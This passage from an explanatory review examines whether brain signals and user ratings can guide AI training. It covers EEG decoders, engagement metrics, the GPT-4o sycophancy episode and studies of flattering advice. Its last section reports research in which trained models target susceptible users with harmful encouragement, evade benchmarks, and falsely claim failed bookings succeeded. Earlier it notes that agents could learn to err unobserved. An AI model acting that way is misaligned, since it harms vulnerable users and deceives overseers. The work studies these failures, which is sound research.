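New Atlas' *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* illustrates this with a household robot. If the user wants water and the robot brings coffee, the goal is wrong. If it walks past a bottle beside her and fills a glass in the kitchen, the goal is right but the method may surprise her. The calendar assistant could go wrong in the same two ways. If the user left the two appointments overlapping on purpose because she plans to skip one, the assistant had the wrong goal. If she wanted the clash resolved by moving the other appointment, it had the right goal but used the wrong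 method.

The researchers recorded EEG while people watched an AI perform tasks. They found different patterns for wrong goals and unexpected methods, and a third pattern when both occurred together. They then trained a deep-learning model to recognise these patterns. KAIST's announcement gives neither the number of participants nor the model's accuracy, so it doesn't show how often the model confuses the two kinds of error. If a robot fetching water misclassified an objection to its route as an objection to its goal, it would put down the water and fetch something else.

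The evidence that an agent adapts better with these signals comes from simulation. When a simulated person's goal suddenly changed, an agent using both signals adjusted faster than agents using one signal or observed behaviour alone. It also adapted faster than existing methods when some of the neural feedback was missing. New Atlas points out that no freely operating robot read a person's EEG and corrected its own behaviour. The signals are noisier and harder to record when people move outside the laboratory.

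Knowing that a goal is wrong doesn't tell the agent which goal is right. Suppose a robot thinks the user wants coffee with probability 0.5, water with probability 0.3 and tea with probability 0.2. It brings coffee, and a decoder reading the user's brain signals reports a wrong goal. If the decoder gives this report for 80% of wrong goals and 20% of right ones, the probabilities become 0.20 for coffee, 0.48 for water and 0.32 for tea. The robot should now try water, but only because it already thought water more likely than tea. The brain signal gave it no information about which of those two the user wanted, which the user could have provided by saying "water".

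### Surprise is not disapproval

A prediction error is the difference between what happened and what a person expected. If she expects an outcome worth E and gets one worth R, the reward prediction error is δ = R − E. *Spatiotemporal neural characterization of prediction error valence and surprise during reward learning* (Fouragnan, Queirazza and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the error's valence (whether δ is positive or negative) from surprise (the size of δ, regardless of sign). The invented values below show how both can differ from approval, on a scale where the user is satisfied with anything worth 4 or more.

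| What the calendar assistant does | Expected | Actual | δ | Surprise | User's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a better time than she hoped for | 5 | 9 | +4 | 4 | Approves |
| Moves the meeting to a terrible time | 5 | 1 | −4 | 4 | Disapproves |
| Makes the same bad move for the tenth time | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Disapproves |
| Makes a bad move, but not as bad as usual | 1 | 3 | +2 | 2 | Disapproves |

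A decoder that responds only to surprise can't distinguish the first row from the second, so it would penalise the assistant for doing unusually well. A decoder that also detects valence would classify those two correctly but still miss the disapproval in the last two. If an agent repeated a mistake until its user expected it, its reward could then improve without its behaviour changing. MacGlashan and colleagues found that trainers' deliberate praise and punishment similarly depended on the learner's current behaviour.

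Researchers still dispute whether EEG can isolate valence, meaning whether an outcome is better or worse than expected. *Single-trial modeling separates multiple overlapping prediction errors during reward processing* (Hoy, Steiner and Knight, 2021) studied people doing a timing task in which the value, size and probability of the outcomes varied separately. One EEG effect appeared to reflect valence, but when the researchers analysed good and bad outcomes separately, it turned out to come from two overlapping responses to the size of the prediction error. The study used a reward task rather than having people watch robots, and it doesn't rule out other signals of disapproval. But a classifier can separate right from wrong actions well in an experiment just because the wrong ones were more surprising.

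Experimenters could test whether a decoder is detecting errors or only surprise by including pleasant surprises and expected failures. If it reports an error after a pleasant surprise but not after an expected failure, it is detecting surprise. This test is especially important for Neural Value Alignment, which responds to a reward prediction error by looking for a new goal. A robot using it might otherwise change goals after unexpectedly bringing its user something better than she had asked for.

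The response may also depend on whether the task matters to the person. In *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents*, brain activity differed between a human partner's errors and an artificial partner's only when the participant and partner shared a goal. Volunteers watching a game agent have little reason to care whether it wins. *Toward brain-trained humanoid robots* notes that researchers have typically recorded reward and error signals from people who were only watching a robot. It also contrasts tasks with a clear objective, such as reaching a destination, with more open-ended decisions, such as which destination to choose. A calendar user is often making the second kind of decision, where it is less clear what counts as an error.

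### Errors that the user misses

An ErrP occurs when a person detects an error, so it can't reveal one that she doesn't notice. A programmer who overlooks a leap-year bug produces no error response, and neither does a calendar user who is looking at another screen when the agent wrongly moves a meeting.

The formula r = 1 − p makes matters worse by counting the absence of an ErrP as approval. If the user is looking elsewhere and the decoder gives p = 0.1, the agent earns a reward of 0.9 whatever it did. An agent trained this way could learn to make its mistakes when nobody is looking. A designer could use an eye tracker to check whether the user saw the action, and give no neural reward if she didn't. This would remove false approval of unseen actions, but the user could still see a change without realizing it was wrong.

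### When to act on an error signal

The errors that average out in training matter much more when an agent uses the signal to stop a particular action. Suppose 5% of an assistant's actions are wrong, the user notices every one, and the decoder is right 80% of the time for both correct and wrong actions. In 100 actions it raises about 23 alarms, 19 of them false. If each alarm reversed an action, the assistant would mostly undo correct actions. Researchers on brain-computer interfaces call this the Midas touch problem, in which a system treats a passing reaction as a command.

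The same alarm is far more informative if the agent was already uncertain. After a routine action with a 5% chance of being wrong, an alarm raises that chance to only 17%. If the agent estimated a 50% chance that it had misunderstood the request, the alarm raises this to 80%. An assistant could therefore ignore most alarms after routine actions and ask the user when an alarm follows an action it was unsure about.

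*Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) similarly argues for deciding case by case whether to use EEG, because EEG can improve predictions on average and still make some of them worse. It defines the gain from EEG in each case as the reduction in prediction error when a system adds EEG to its other information. Under log loss, a standard measure of prediction error, raising the probability given to the correct answer from 0.6 to 0.8 is a gain of 0.29. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 is a loss of 0.25, although the system would still pick the correct answer.

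A second measure in the same paper compares the prediction with others made from randomly mismatched data, to check whether any gain comes from the person's brain response at that moment. The same check would be useful for the robot experiments. Researchers could shuffle the brain recordings among the robot's actions, retrain the decoder and train the robot again. If the robot learned just as well, the improvement would have come from something other than people's reactions to what it did.

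## Can brain signals show agreement with a chatbot?

A robot's mistake usually happens at a definite moment, such as when its arm hits a bottle, but a reader may object to a chatbot's facts, tone or moral stance at any point in its answer, sometimes only after the last sentence. In experiments, EEG has distinguished readers' responses to false and true statements somewhat better than chance. It has done rather better at distinguishing very satisfied readers from very dissatisfied ones. Attempts to detect moral agreement from a single EEG reading have failed so far.

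### Wrong facts and objectionable opinions

Gherman and Zander recorded EEG from 13 students who read 320 statements one word at a time. The claim in each statement became clear only at the last word. Half were about facts, such as "A baby cat is called a puppy." The other half were opinions on immigration, racism, gender equality and LGBTQ rights, presented as YouTube comments on a news clip the participants had just watched. One comment called for imprisoning Iranian women who don't cover their heads, while another called for women in Iran to have more independence. The researchers had selected participants with egalitarian views, so they could predict which comments each person would agree with.

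Participants pressed a button after every statement to give their verdict, and the researchers discarded readings where the verdict was unexpected. They trained a separate classifier for each person on 80% of the remaining readings and tested it on the other 20%.

| Comparison | Accuracy in calibration | Accuracy on held-out readings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect fact | 66% | 62% |
| Morally charged or neutral word | 78% | 76% |
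| Agreement or disagreement with a moral opinion | 49% | 52% |

Chance is about 50% in every row. Calibration accuracy for facts was significantly above chance in 12 of the 13 participants. For moral agreement, it was significantly above chance in only one, which is about how many we would expect by luck.

The classifier was best at separating moral words from neutral ones, but this result reveals the least about readers' values. The moral words came at the end of a sentence after a short pause, while neutral words such as "about" and "idea" came in the middle. Moral words also tend to be more emotional. Gherman and Zander acknowledge that the classifier may have picked up these differences. Even a perfect detector of this kind would show only that a topic was sensitive, not which side the reader took.

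The attempt to decode moral agreement failed under favourable conditions: the opinions were blunt, the videos were meant to rouse feelings, and each classifier was trained on data from the person it was tested on. Gherman and Zander also cite an earlier analysis of two other experiments, which found no significant accuracy for single readings either. But the experiment had only 13 participants, so it can't rule out a weak signal. Judging by the spread of the held-out results, the true average accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 57%.

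The brain seems to carry information about such attitudes. *Default egocentrism* used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen throughout the brain, to classify whether people supported, opposed or were neutral about social and political positions. *Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that moral violations in short texts produced an earlier EEG response than words that made no sense. However, fMRI requires a scanner, and the EEG result is a difference between averages over many readings, so noise can hide it in any single reading.

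### From single words to conversation

Zander and a different group of colleagues then tried spoken conversation. In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) first trained a separate "agreement" decoder for each of two men, who watched a cursor jump around a grid and judged whether each jump was acceptable for reaching a target. The decoders were right 67.4% and 64.1% of the time, and anything above 56.2% counted as better than chance.

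The same two men then talked to an AI agent that read out 60 sentences whose last words ranged from likely to unlikely. In one with an unlikely ending, a woman eating soup could taste "the mold". If the decoders worked in conversation, their output should have changed after the unlikely words. Instead it fluctuated throughout, with no clear response to particular words, and the researchers didn't calculate an accuracy.

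Timing is part of the problem. In the grid task, the software records when the cursor jumps and can examine the next fraction of a second. A listener can object to a chatbot at any point, so the decoder has to find the reaction as well as interpret it. Mihić Zidar and colleagues also suspect that the two tasks involve different judgements, since a jump goes either towards the target or away from it, whereas how well a word fits depends on its context. "Agreement" here meant that something matched the person's expectations, which isn't the same as approval.

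Decoders of mental workload transferred a little better. Two other men calibrated theirs by alternating between subtraction and rest, and the decoders reached accuracies of 67.8% and 81.0%. The men then took part in a ten-round spelling contest run by an AI agent. As the words got harder, decoded workload rose significantly in one man but not in the other. Both got the words in the same order, so tiredness or longer stretches of speech could also explain the rise. A chatbot could use a workload signal to decide when to simplify an explanation, but not to find out whether the user accepts it.

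### Satisfied and dissatisfied readers

A larger study, *Decoding user satisfaction during reading of pre-defined question–answer pairs* (Park, Mansour and colleagues, 2026), measured satisfaction with whole answers. Thirty people read 50 AI-generated answers for 12 seconds each and rated them from 1 to 5. A neural network distinguished "very satisfied" from "very dissatisfied" readings with an average accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.52 for always guessing the more common rating.

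This comparison left out readings with the middle three ratings, which were nearly half of the total. The researchers had also used ratings from 96 people online to choose answers likely to provoke strong reactions. Most everyday answers are probably neither delightful nor terrible, and the study doesn't show how well the decoder would handle those.

Some of the signal may also have come from outside the brain. Very dissatisfied readers showed weaker high-frequency activity on the right side of the head during the first four seconds. Facial muscles produce electrical activity in the same frequency range, so changes in expression could have contributed. Park and colleagues consider this unlikely because the effect appeared on only one side, though they did not record eye movements separately. Facial expressions would still be useful feedback, but a camera could detect them, so the 64-electrode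 cap would be unnecessary.

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar accuracy with pictures. Ten people each judged 130 AI-generated images twice, and the researchers excluded images on which a person's two verdicts differed. The best decoder distinguished satisfied from unsatisfied reactions 80.7% of the time, against 50% by chance.

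They also used the decoder to change what the user saw. If the decoder put the probability of satisfaction below 0.5, an AI model criticised the image, rewrote the prompt and produced another image. This repeated until the decoder detected satisfaction or the attempts ran out. With OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator, the share of satisfactory images rose from 65% to 92%.

That comparison is with the first image, however, not with images revised without EEG. The model that rewrites the prompt receives both the image and the original request, so it may detect that a picture has six ice cubes instead of seven without using the EEG signal. To measure what the EEG contributed, Zhang and colleagues would need to revise a second set of images the same number of times without using the decoder's output.

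### What the text already reveals

As the ice-cube example suggests, a stricter test is whether brain signals reveal anything that software can't work out from the output itself. In *VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, 21 people compared pairs of answers from vision-language models, which respond to images as well as text. Their EEG predicted their preferences better than random noise did, but combining it with existing reward models did not beat the reward models alone.

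The most favourable result comes from Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, who trained a language model on preferences decoded from people's EEG as they read. Their method has three steps:

1. They took existing recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews, each with a label of positive, neutral or negative. They paired positive sentences with neutral or negative ones and counted the positive sentence as the preferred one.
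2. They trained a decoder, based on the language model Llama 3 8B, to give each sentence a score s, using both its words and the EEG recorded as people read each word.
3. For sentences left out of the decoder's training, they let its scores decide which of each pair was preferred. They then used DPO to train a smaller language model, GPT-2 Large, on these decoded preferences.

For each pair, the decoder's training reduces the loss

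log(1 + exp(−[s(preferred) − s(rejected)]))

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred sentence scores 2 points higher than the other and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so training mostly corrects pairs that the decoder ranks in the wrong order.

The decoder picked the positive sentence 82.9% of the time, compared with 79.3% using the text alone and 75.4% using the text plus random noise. Adding EEG therefore eliminated about a sixth of the errors made with text alone. Harada and Oseki then compared sources of feedback on 506 pairs that also had human ratings. The model trained on decoded preferences wrote reviews about as positive as those of the model trained on human ratings.

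Sentiment is an easy target for this method. The words of a review largely reveal its sentiment, which is why text alone scored 79.3%. Readers tend to agree on whether a review is positive, so each review needs only one label. The 12 readers were also asked to judge sentiment, so they were paying attention to it.

More fundamentally, nobody asked the readers which sentence they preferred. A reader who enjoyed a scathing review would still have counted as preferring the praise. In one test, the trained model was given the opening of a negative review, in which the reviewer asked whether we really need a 77-minute film to tell us something, and it answered "Absolutely!" The training was meant to produce this kind of response, but someone who wanted an honest review wouldn't approve of it. Training on preferences decoded from text alone produced a comparable model, so the final test could show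 little about what the EEG added.

### Will it work for someone new?

None of these results shows that a decoder can read a new user's reactions to language. Gherman and Zander calibrated a decoder for each person, as did Mihić Zidar and colleagues. Harada and Oseki tested their decoder on new sentences but not on new readers. Zhang and colleagues don't say in their main text whether the people in the test had also supplied training data.

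Park and colleagues pooled the readings from all 30 people before dividing them into training and test sets, so a decoder could score well by recognising individuals without detecting satisfaction. If one participant was very dissatisfied in 20 of her 26 readings, a network that recognised her brain activity and always guessed "dissatisfied" would be right 77% of the time. Everyone also read the same 50 answers, so the network may have learned to recognise certain answers, perhaps from how their length affected people's eye movements. They describe their 81% result as a demonstration of feasibility and recommend testing on people left out of training.

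Experiments with robots and games suggest that accuracy on new people could vary widely. Kim and colleagues' classifiers worked on most new people, but Santaniello and colleagues' classifiers mostly failed without calibration.

A chatbot that read brain signals would therefore probably need a calibration session with each user. Calibrating on facts is straightforward because the correct labels are already known. For satisfaction or moral agreement, the user would have to supply the labels, which is the explicit feedback that the brain signal was supposed to replace. One session would still be less work than rating every answer, if the calibration lasted. Gherman and Zander note that current systems need a lengthy calibration for each task, person and type of electrode.

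### Why a single reading can't justify a veto

Even after calibration, false alarms would outnumber correct ones if the chatbot were usually right, as with the calendar assistant's error signal. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's statements are wrong and that the decoder is right 66% of the time for wrong and correct statements alike. For 1,000 statements, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
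|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements | 66 | 34 | 100 |
| Correct statements | 306 | 594 | 900 |
| Total | 372 | 628 | 1,000 |

Of the 372 alarms, 66 (about 18%) are correct. A chatbot that withdrew a statement after every alarm would remove 66 wrong statements and 306 correct ones, and would leave 34 wrong ones in place. At the held-out accuracy of 62%, about 15% of alarms would be correct. At an accuracy of 81%, the share would be 32%, and the decoder would need 90% accuracy for half of its alarms to be correct.

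The experiments make decoders look more useful than this because they use roughly equal numbers of each kind of statement. If half of a chatbot's statements were wrong, 66% of the alarms would be correct, but few people would keep using that chatbot.

The chatbot could still respond to an alarm by looking the statement up instead of vetoing it. Looking up only the 372 flagged statements would cover two-thirds of the errors with 37% of the work of checking everything. This would be worthwhile if lookups took a lot of resources and the software had no better way to choose what to check. A language model's own uncertainty might guide that choice just as well without requiring an EEG cap.

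### Combining many readings

Several people's reactions to the same statement are more informative than one person's. The table assumes, as before, that 10% of statements are wrong. It also assumes that each reader's decoder is right 66% of the time, that the decoders' errors are independent, and that the system flags a statement only when more than half of the decoders report an error.

| Readers | Majority verdict is right | Flagged statements that are wrong |
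|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 18% |
| 5 | 78% | 28% |
| 25 | 95% | 69% |
| 101 | More than 99.9% | More than 99% |

Electrical noise and momentary lapses of attention are probably close to independent between readers, so brain signals too weak to veto a statement might still help to train a shared model when combined across many readers. However, most chatbot answers have only one reader. A developer would have to combine reactions to similar statements, and decide which statements are similar enough.

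Combining readings helps much less with moral agreement. If the true accuracy is 50%, no number of readings will help. If it is 52%, a majority verdict would need about 1,700 independent readings to be right 95% of the time. These would all have to come from the same user, because other people's readings can't show what she thinks. Asking her would be much quicker.

Some evidence suggests that many brain readings from one person can reveal broad attitudes. *Early EEG responses to pre-electoral survey items reflect political attitudes* describes classifiers trained to distinguish populist from non-populist survey items by people's brain responses, on the reasoning that items which provoked stronger agreement or disagreement would be easier to classify. It reports that the early responses reflected political attitudes and predicted how people voted. But these results concern general political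 leanings, so they are only weak evidence that brain signals could show whether someone agrees with one sentence in a chatbot's answer.

Averaging also fails when readers make the same mistake. If a false detail is easy to overlook, most of the extra readers will overlook it too. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people an image and then, word by word, a sentence from an AI model's description of it. Half of the sentences contained a hallucination, a false detail the model had made up. Participants caught 86–91% of these, depending on the type. Within about 280 milliseconds, the false word produced a stronger brain response than a correct word did, but only when participants caught the hallucination. Zhu and colleagues could predict hallucinations from EEG, but less well when the participant had missed them.

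Shared false beliefs are worse, because they can make a correct statement look wrong. Gherman and Zander's 66% doesn't include this problem, since they excluded readings where the participant had the facts wrong. Imagine that 80% of a chatbot's users believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and that the decoder reports an error for 66% of the statements a reader thinks are wrong and 34% of the rest. It would then report an error in 60% of readings of "The capital of Australia is Canberra" but only 40% of readings of the Sydney version. A majority vote across five readers' results could still favor either city, but a vote across 1,000 would almost certainly reject Canberra and accept Sydney.

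## Do users' reactions track their interests?

A user who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia may object when a chatbot says "Canberra", but presumably still wants the right answer. The objection shows what the user believes at that moment, and a chatbot that gave in to it would leave the user misinformed. So even a system that reads reactions perfectly has to work out how they relate to what people want and what is good for them.

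A reaction most directly reveals a momentary response, such as pleasure or irritation. Designers usually hope it also reveals the user's considered preference (what she would want after thinking it over with the facts in front of her) or her welfare (how well her life goes). Suppose the supplier cancels Thursday's meeting an hour before it starts, and the calendar user asks her assistant whether she is right to be furious. It agrees and drafts a scathing email. She gives the draft a thumbs-up and sends it unchanged. The next morning she wishes she had waited, and a month later the supplier stops working with her. The assistant's log contains only a thumbs-up and an unedited draft, which look like clear endorsements. If she had instead never regretted the email and blamed the supplier for the break, asking her later wouldn't have revealed the harm either.

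### How longer use can bring less benefit

Many online platforms treat time spent as a sign that users are getting what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can go wrong even if the people running the platform want to help. The paper compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest finishes it, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away.

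Their model splits the user into two selves. System 1 is impulsive, while system 2 thinks ahead, and the model counts system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. She looks at one item after another. While system 2 is interested, an item is worth v̄ to her on average, and looking at it costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability q. But each item also has a probability p of hooking system 1, in which case she moves straight on to the next item without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". If she visits the platform, then on average

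items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that system 2 wants. The second covers the overrun, when the user has had enough but keeps getting hooked. If she expects the net benefit to be negative, she stays away. The table shows the effect of increasing moreishness, with q = 0.8, v̄ = 2 and W = 1.

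| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits would record steady improvement until the user suddenly quit. It also couldn't distinguish this pattern from real improvement. If the content stayed interesting for longer, with q rising to 0.875 and p staying at 0, visits would also grow from 5 items to 8, but the benefit would rise to 8 instead of falling to 2.

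Moreish content isn't always bad, because what hooks system 1 may also be more valuable to system 2. If v̄ rises with moreishness, as v̄ = 2 + 1.25p, the net benefit climbs to 7.25 at p = 0.6 and then falls. Visits are longest at about p = 0.91, where the user looks at nearly 16 items and gains nothing overall. Engagement is therefore a good guide to benefit over only part of the range.

The model is theoretical, and its user is unusually good at judging whether a visit is worthwhile. Someone who misjudges this could keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off. The model also fits some assistants better than others. A companion chatbot that ends every answer with a tempting question might raise p, but a long session spent fixing a bug is more likely to annoy a programmer than to hook them.

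### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

Researchers have to ask people what they want, as well as watch what they do, to find out whether engagement and preference diverge in practice. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted more like them.

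The table shows how the engagement-based selection differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary. Differences of around 0.2 SD usually count as small.

| Measure | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
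| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter had found in its own experiments that this ranking made people spend more time on the site. Yet readers only slightly preferred the tweets it selected to the most recent ones overall, and for political tweets they preferred the most recent. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and it was misleading for political tweets.

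One remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking each person's roughly 20 tweets and keeping the ten that the person had rated most wanted. The result was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, mostly because it removed tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so people apparently objected mainly to hostility towards their own.

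The researchers corrected a fault in the stated preferences with a small rule about content. They broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, which made the timeline much less hostile without showing readers more of their own side. However, the simulation had only 20 tweets to choose from, and about half of them had already been selected for engagement. Participants also answered straight after reading each tweet, so their answers were more deliberate than a click but not necessarily what they would say a week later. The study did not measure anyone's welfare. As Milli and colleagues note, experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found that the platforms' ranking had no significant effect on how hostile users felt towards political opponents.

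### The GPT-4o update

A thumbs-up is a more deliberate signal than time spent, but it can also fail to track users' interests. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

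OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. According to its fuller account, training combined several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked an answer. The update added another, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give during ordinary use. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

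A small change in how training weights its reward signals can make a model more flattering. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.9. Training favours the frank answer if the ratings reward has less than a third of the total weight, and the flattering answer if it has more.

It is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs data.

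The accounts are more informative about why OpenAI's release tests failed. Its evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. An A/B test based on users' approval was unlikely to catch the sycophancy, because OpenAI had trained the update partly to win that approval. OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but no release test checked for it.

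OpenAI has since promised to add such tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good. It doesn't report how well these changes work. Even when users' reactions are unsafe to train on, they can help developers notice problems. They did so after this release, when OpenAI was monitoring them along with other signals and decided within days that something was wrong.

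### What flattering advice does to people

Whether flattery harms people or only annoys them is a separate question. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common flattery is. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. All the models were available by mid-2025, so newer ones may do better.

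The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined being the writer in one of four such disputes and read an AI response that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The table shows how people who got the flattering version differed from the others.

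| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right (7-point scale) | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (7-point scale) | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the response's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the model again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Participants also trusted the flattering model more. They called it fair or objective about as often as they did the critical one, so many apparently didn't notice that it was taking their side and would have had no reason to complain.

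The comparison in the second experiment exaggerates the case against flattery, because the alternative was a model told to disapprove. The researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants had probably behaved well and were right to give a low rating to a model that insisted otherwise. A neutral adviser might have earned ratings as high as the flatterer's. The first experiment has less of this problem because its critical response agreed with the forum's verdict. Neither experiment followed people long enough to learn whether they apologised or whether their relationships suffered. But because both assigned participants at random, they do establish that the version people rated more highly also made them less willing to make amends.

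### Conversations that people rate highly and later regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar effects in real use of Anthropic's Claude. They define a conversation as disempowering if it leads the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't authentically hers, or act against her values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's authentic values, so they mostly measured the potential for these effects. An assistant might create that potential by confirming a user's belief that her family is spying on her, declaring that her partner is abusive, or writing every message she sends him.

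Claude models labelled 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They labelled 0.076% as having severe potential for false beliefs, the most common kind of severe potential. That would be about 76,000 conversations a day at a service with 100 million a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development.

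To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers used a separate set of over 500,000 that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three effects received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern changed when the transcript contained signs that the harm had already happened:

- Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave more positive ratings than average.
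- Users who appeared to have acted against their values, or judged against them, gave far fewer.

Many users in the second group had sent a message the assistant drafted, then returned to say they regretted it. The researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases, which partly explains the low ratings. This group leaves out people who regretted a message but never came back to say so. The study also can't show how a user would have rated a better answer to the same question. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

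Still, the contrast helps in judging one proposed remedy, collecting ratings later. Delayed ratings would probably show when a user regrets sending an email, since the user has seen its consequences by then. They would reveal far fewer false beliefs, because most users who had adopted one went on believing it. To detect these, a developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the user's judgement, such as whether the claim is true.

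Evidence that training on delayed ratings works is scarce. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would heavily weight long-term satisfaction, but gave no results. Sharma and colleagues recommend research on training with long-term outcomes and suggest that assistants check in with users periodically, but tested neither idea. They cite two randomised trials that measured well-being after sustained use of AI, neither of which found a lasting benefit.

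The researchers also tested whether the preference models (also called reward models) that developers use for training favour disempowering answers. Theirs had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then had the preference model pick the best from larger and larger groups. The share of disempowering answers among its picks should have risen with group size if the model favoured them, or fallen if it disfavoured them, but it barely changed. The preference model was therefore less biased than raw user ratings would suggest, but it offered little protection against disempowering answers. The prompts weren't typical of real use, and the model that labelled the answers was sometimes inconsistent.

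### Models that learn whom to manipulate

An average can hide serious harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the ratings of simulated users. Each round, the current model talked to the users, and the researchers trained it with KTO, the method that Liu and colleagues tried on chat logs. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about urges, such as the urge to take drugs. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to give it within a few rounds, despite its earlier safety training.

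The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible in this way, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned from users' descriptions which ones were susceptible. It encouraged those users and treated the others properly. An example with invented ratings shows why training leads to this behavior. Suppose ordinary users rate sound advice 0.8 and harmful encouragement 0.1, while susceptible users rate sound advice 0.3 and harmful encouragement 0.9. The model then earns the highest ratings by giving sound advice to ordinary users and harmful encouragement to susceptible ones.

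| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.790 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.116 |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 0.802 |

The targeted policy earns the highest rating, and it would look like a slight improvement in an A/B test. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

Standard release tests also missed the harmful behaviour. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored about the same as the original on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, presumably because they lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour. Asking the model to write out its reasoning didn't reliably expose the behaviour either, because the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers need to inspect conversations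 like those used in training, which outsiders generally can't do.

They also tried two remedies during training. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. For the other remedy, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, filtered out harmful conversations before training, regardless of the user's reaction. One version of the filter used a list of written principles. The filters often helped, but none was clearly best.

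In the most revealing failure, users asked the assistant to book something, but its booking tool always returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With a filter in place, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip. Like Composer's unnecessary questions, this avoided a bad score without doing the job. A written rule against lying is fairly easy to enforce because a judge can compare the claim with the tool's output, but it is much harder to tell whether an assistant that mentions bad weather in New York is being helpful or evasive.

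These results show what training can do if such users exist, but they don't measure how common such users are. The researchers programmed the simulated users to reward harm and described the susceptible ones in ways that suggested gullibility or dependence, although the result held even when the descriptions didn't explicitly call them gullible. The models were small and are now old. More capable models may be better at identifying susceptible users, though a more capable filter may also catch more manipulation.

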